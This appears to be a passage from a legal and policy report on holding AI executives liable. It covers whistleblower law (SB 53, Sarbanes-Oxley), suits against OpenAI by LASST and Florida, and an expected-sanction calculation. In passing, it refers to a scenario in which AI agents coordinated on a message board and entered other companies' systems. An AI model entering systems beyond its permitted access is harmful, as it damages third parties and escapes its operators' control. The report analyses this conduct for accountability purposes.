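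California's SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and generally have to pass its reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. The quarterly reports could matter more for personal liability than the ban on retaliation, because they create a record of what officers and directors were told. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who came across the agents' message board might not qualify.

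Federal law protects only some whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and the SEC can pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. Neither covers an employee whose only complaint is that a model is dangerous. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was meant to protect such employees. Anthropic's draft bill would also protect whistleblowers. No federal proposal in the public debate offers AI whistleblowers a reward like the SEC's, which can compensate an employee for a ruined career.

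Private claimants can demand documents once a court lets their case proceed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the suit and has cited the technical report it published, its slower development and a model it held back. LASST may first have to show that it has a right to sue, because the unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. Hugging Face or another company whose systems the agents entered would find that easier to show.

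Dickinson Wright reports that a leading AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those terms may determine whether the provider or its customer finally pays, but they are less of an obstacle to a suit by a stranger whose computers an agent damages, because the stranger never agreed to them.

Florida has gone further than any private claimant. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued both OpenAI and Altman personally, mainly under consumer protection law. He has asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe. To hold Altman liable, Florida will probably have to show that he took part in misleading the public or had the authority to stop it. The case also concerns what OpenAI told consumers more than how it contained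 its agents. Still, a state official can bring this claim without waiting for Congress or the Justice Department, and the case could require Altman to answer questions under oath.

The deterrence example from the start of this report gives a rough idea of how much such cases might add. Under captured oversight, the executive who stood to gain $5 million from an early release expected a sanction of only $0.8 million. Suppose whistleblowers raise the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.5. The expected criminal sanction rises to $2 million. Suppose also that a private claimant sues in half the detected cases, wins 40 per cent of them and costs the executive $20 million each time:

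0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $20 million = $2 million

Together the two threats give her an expected loss of $4 million, five times as much as before but still slightly less than her gain. If the company and its insurer paid 90 per cent of the civil damages, her expected loss would fall to $2.2 million.
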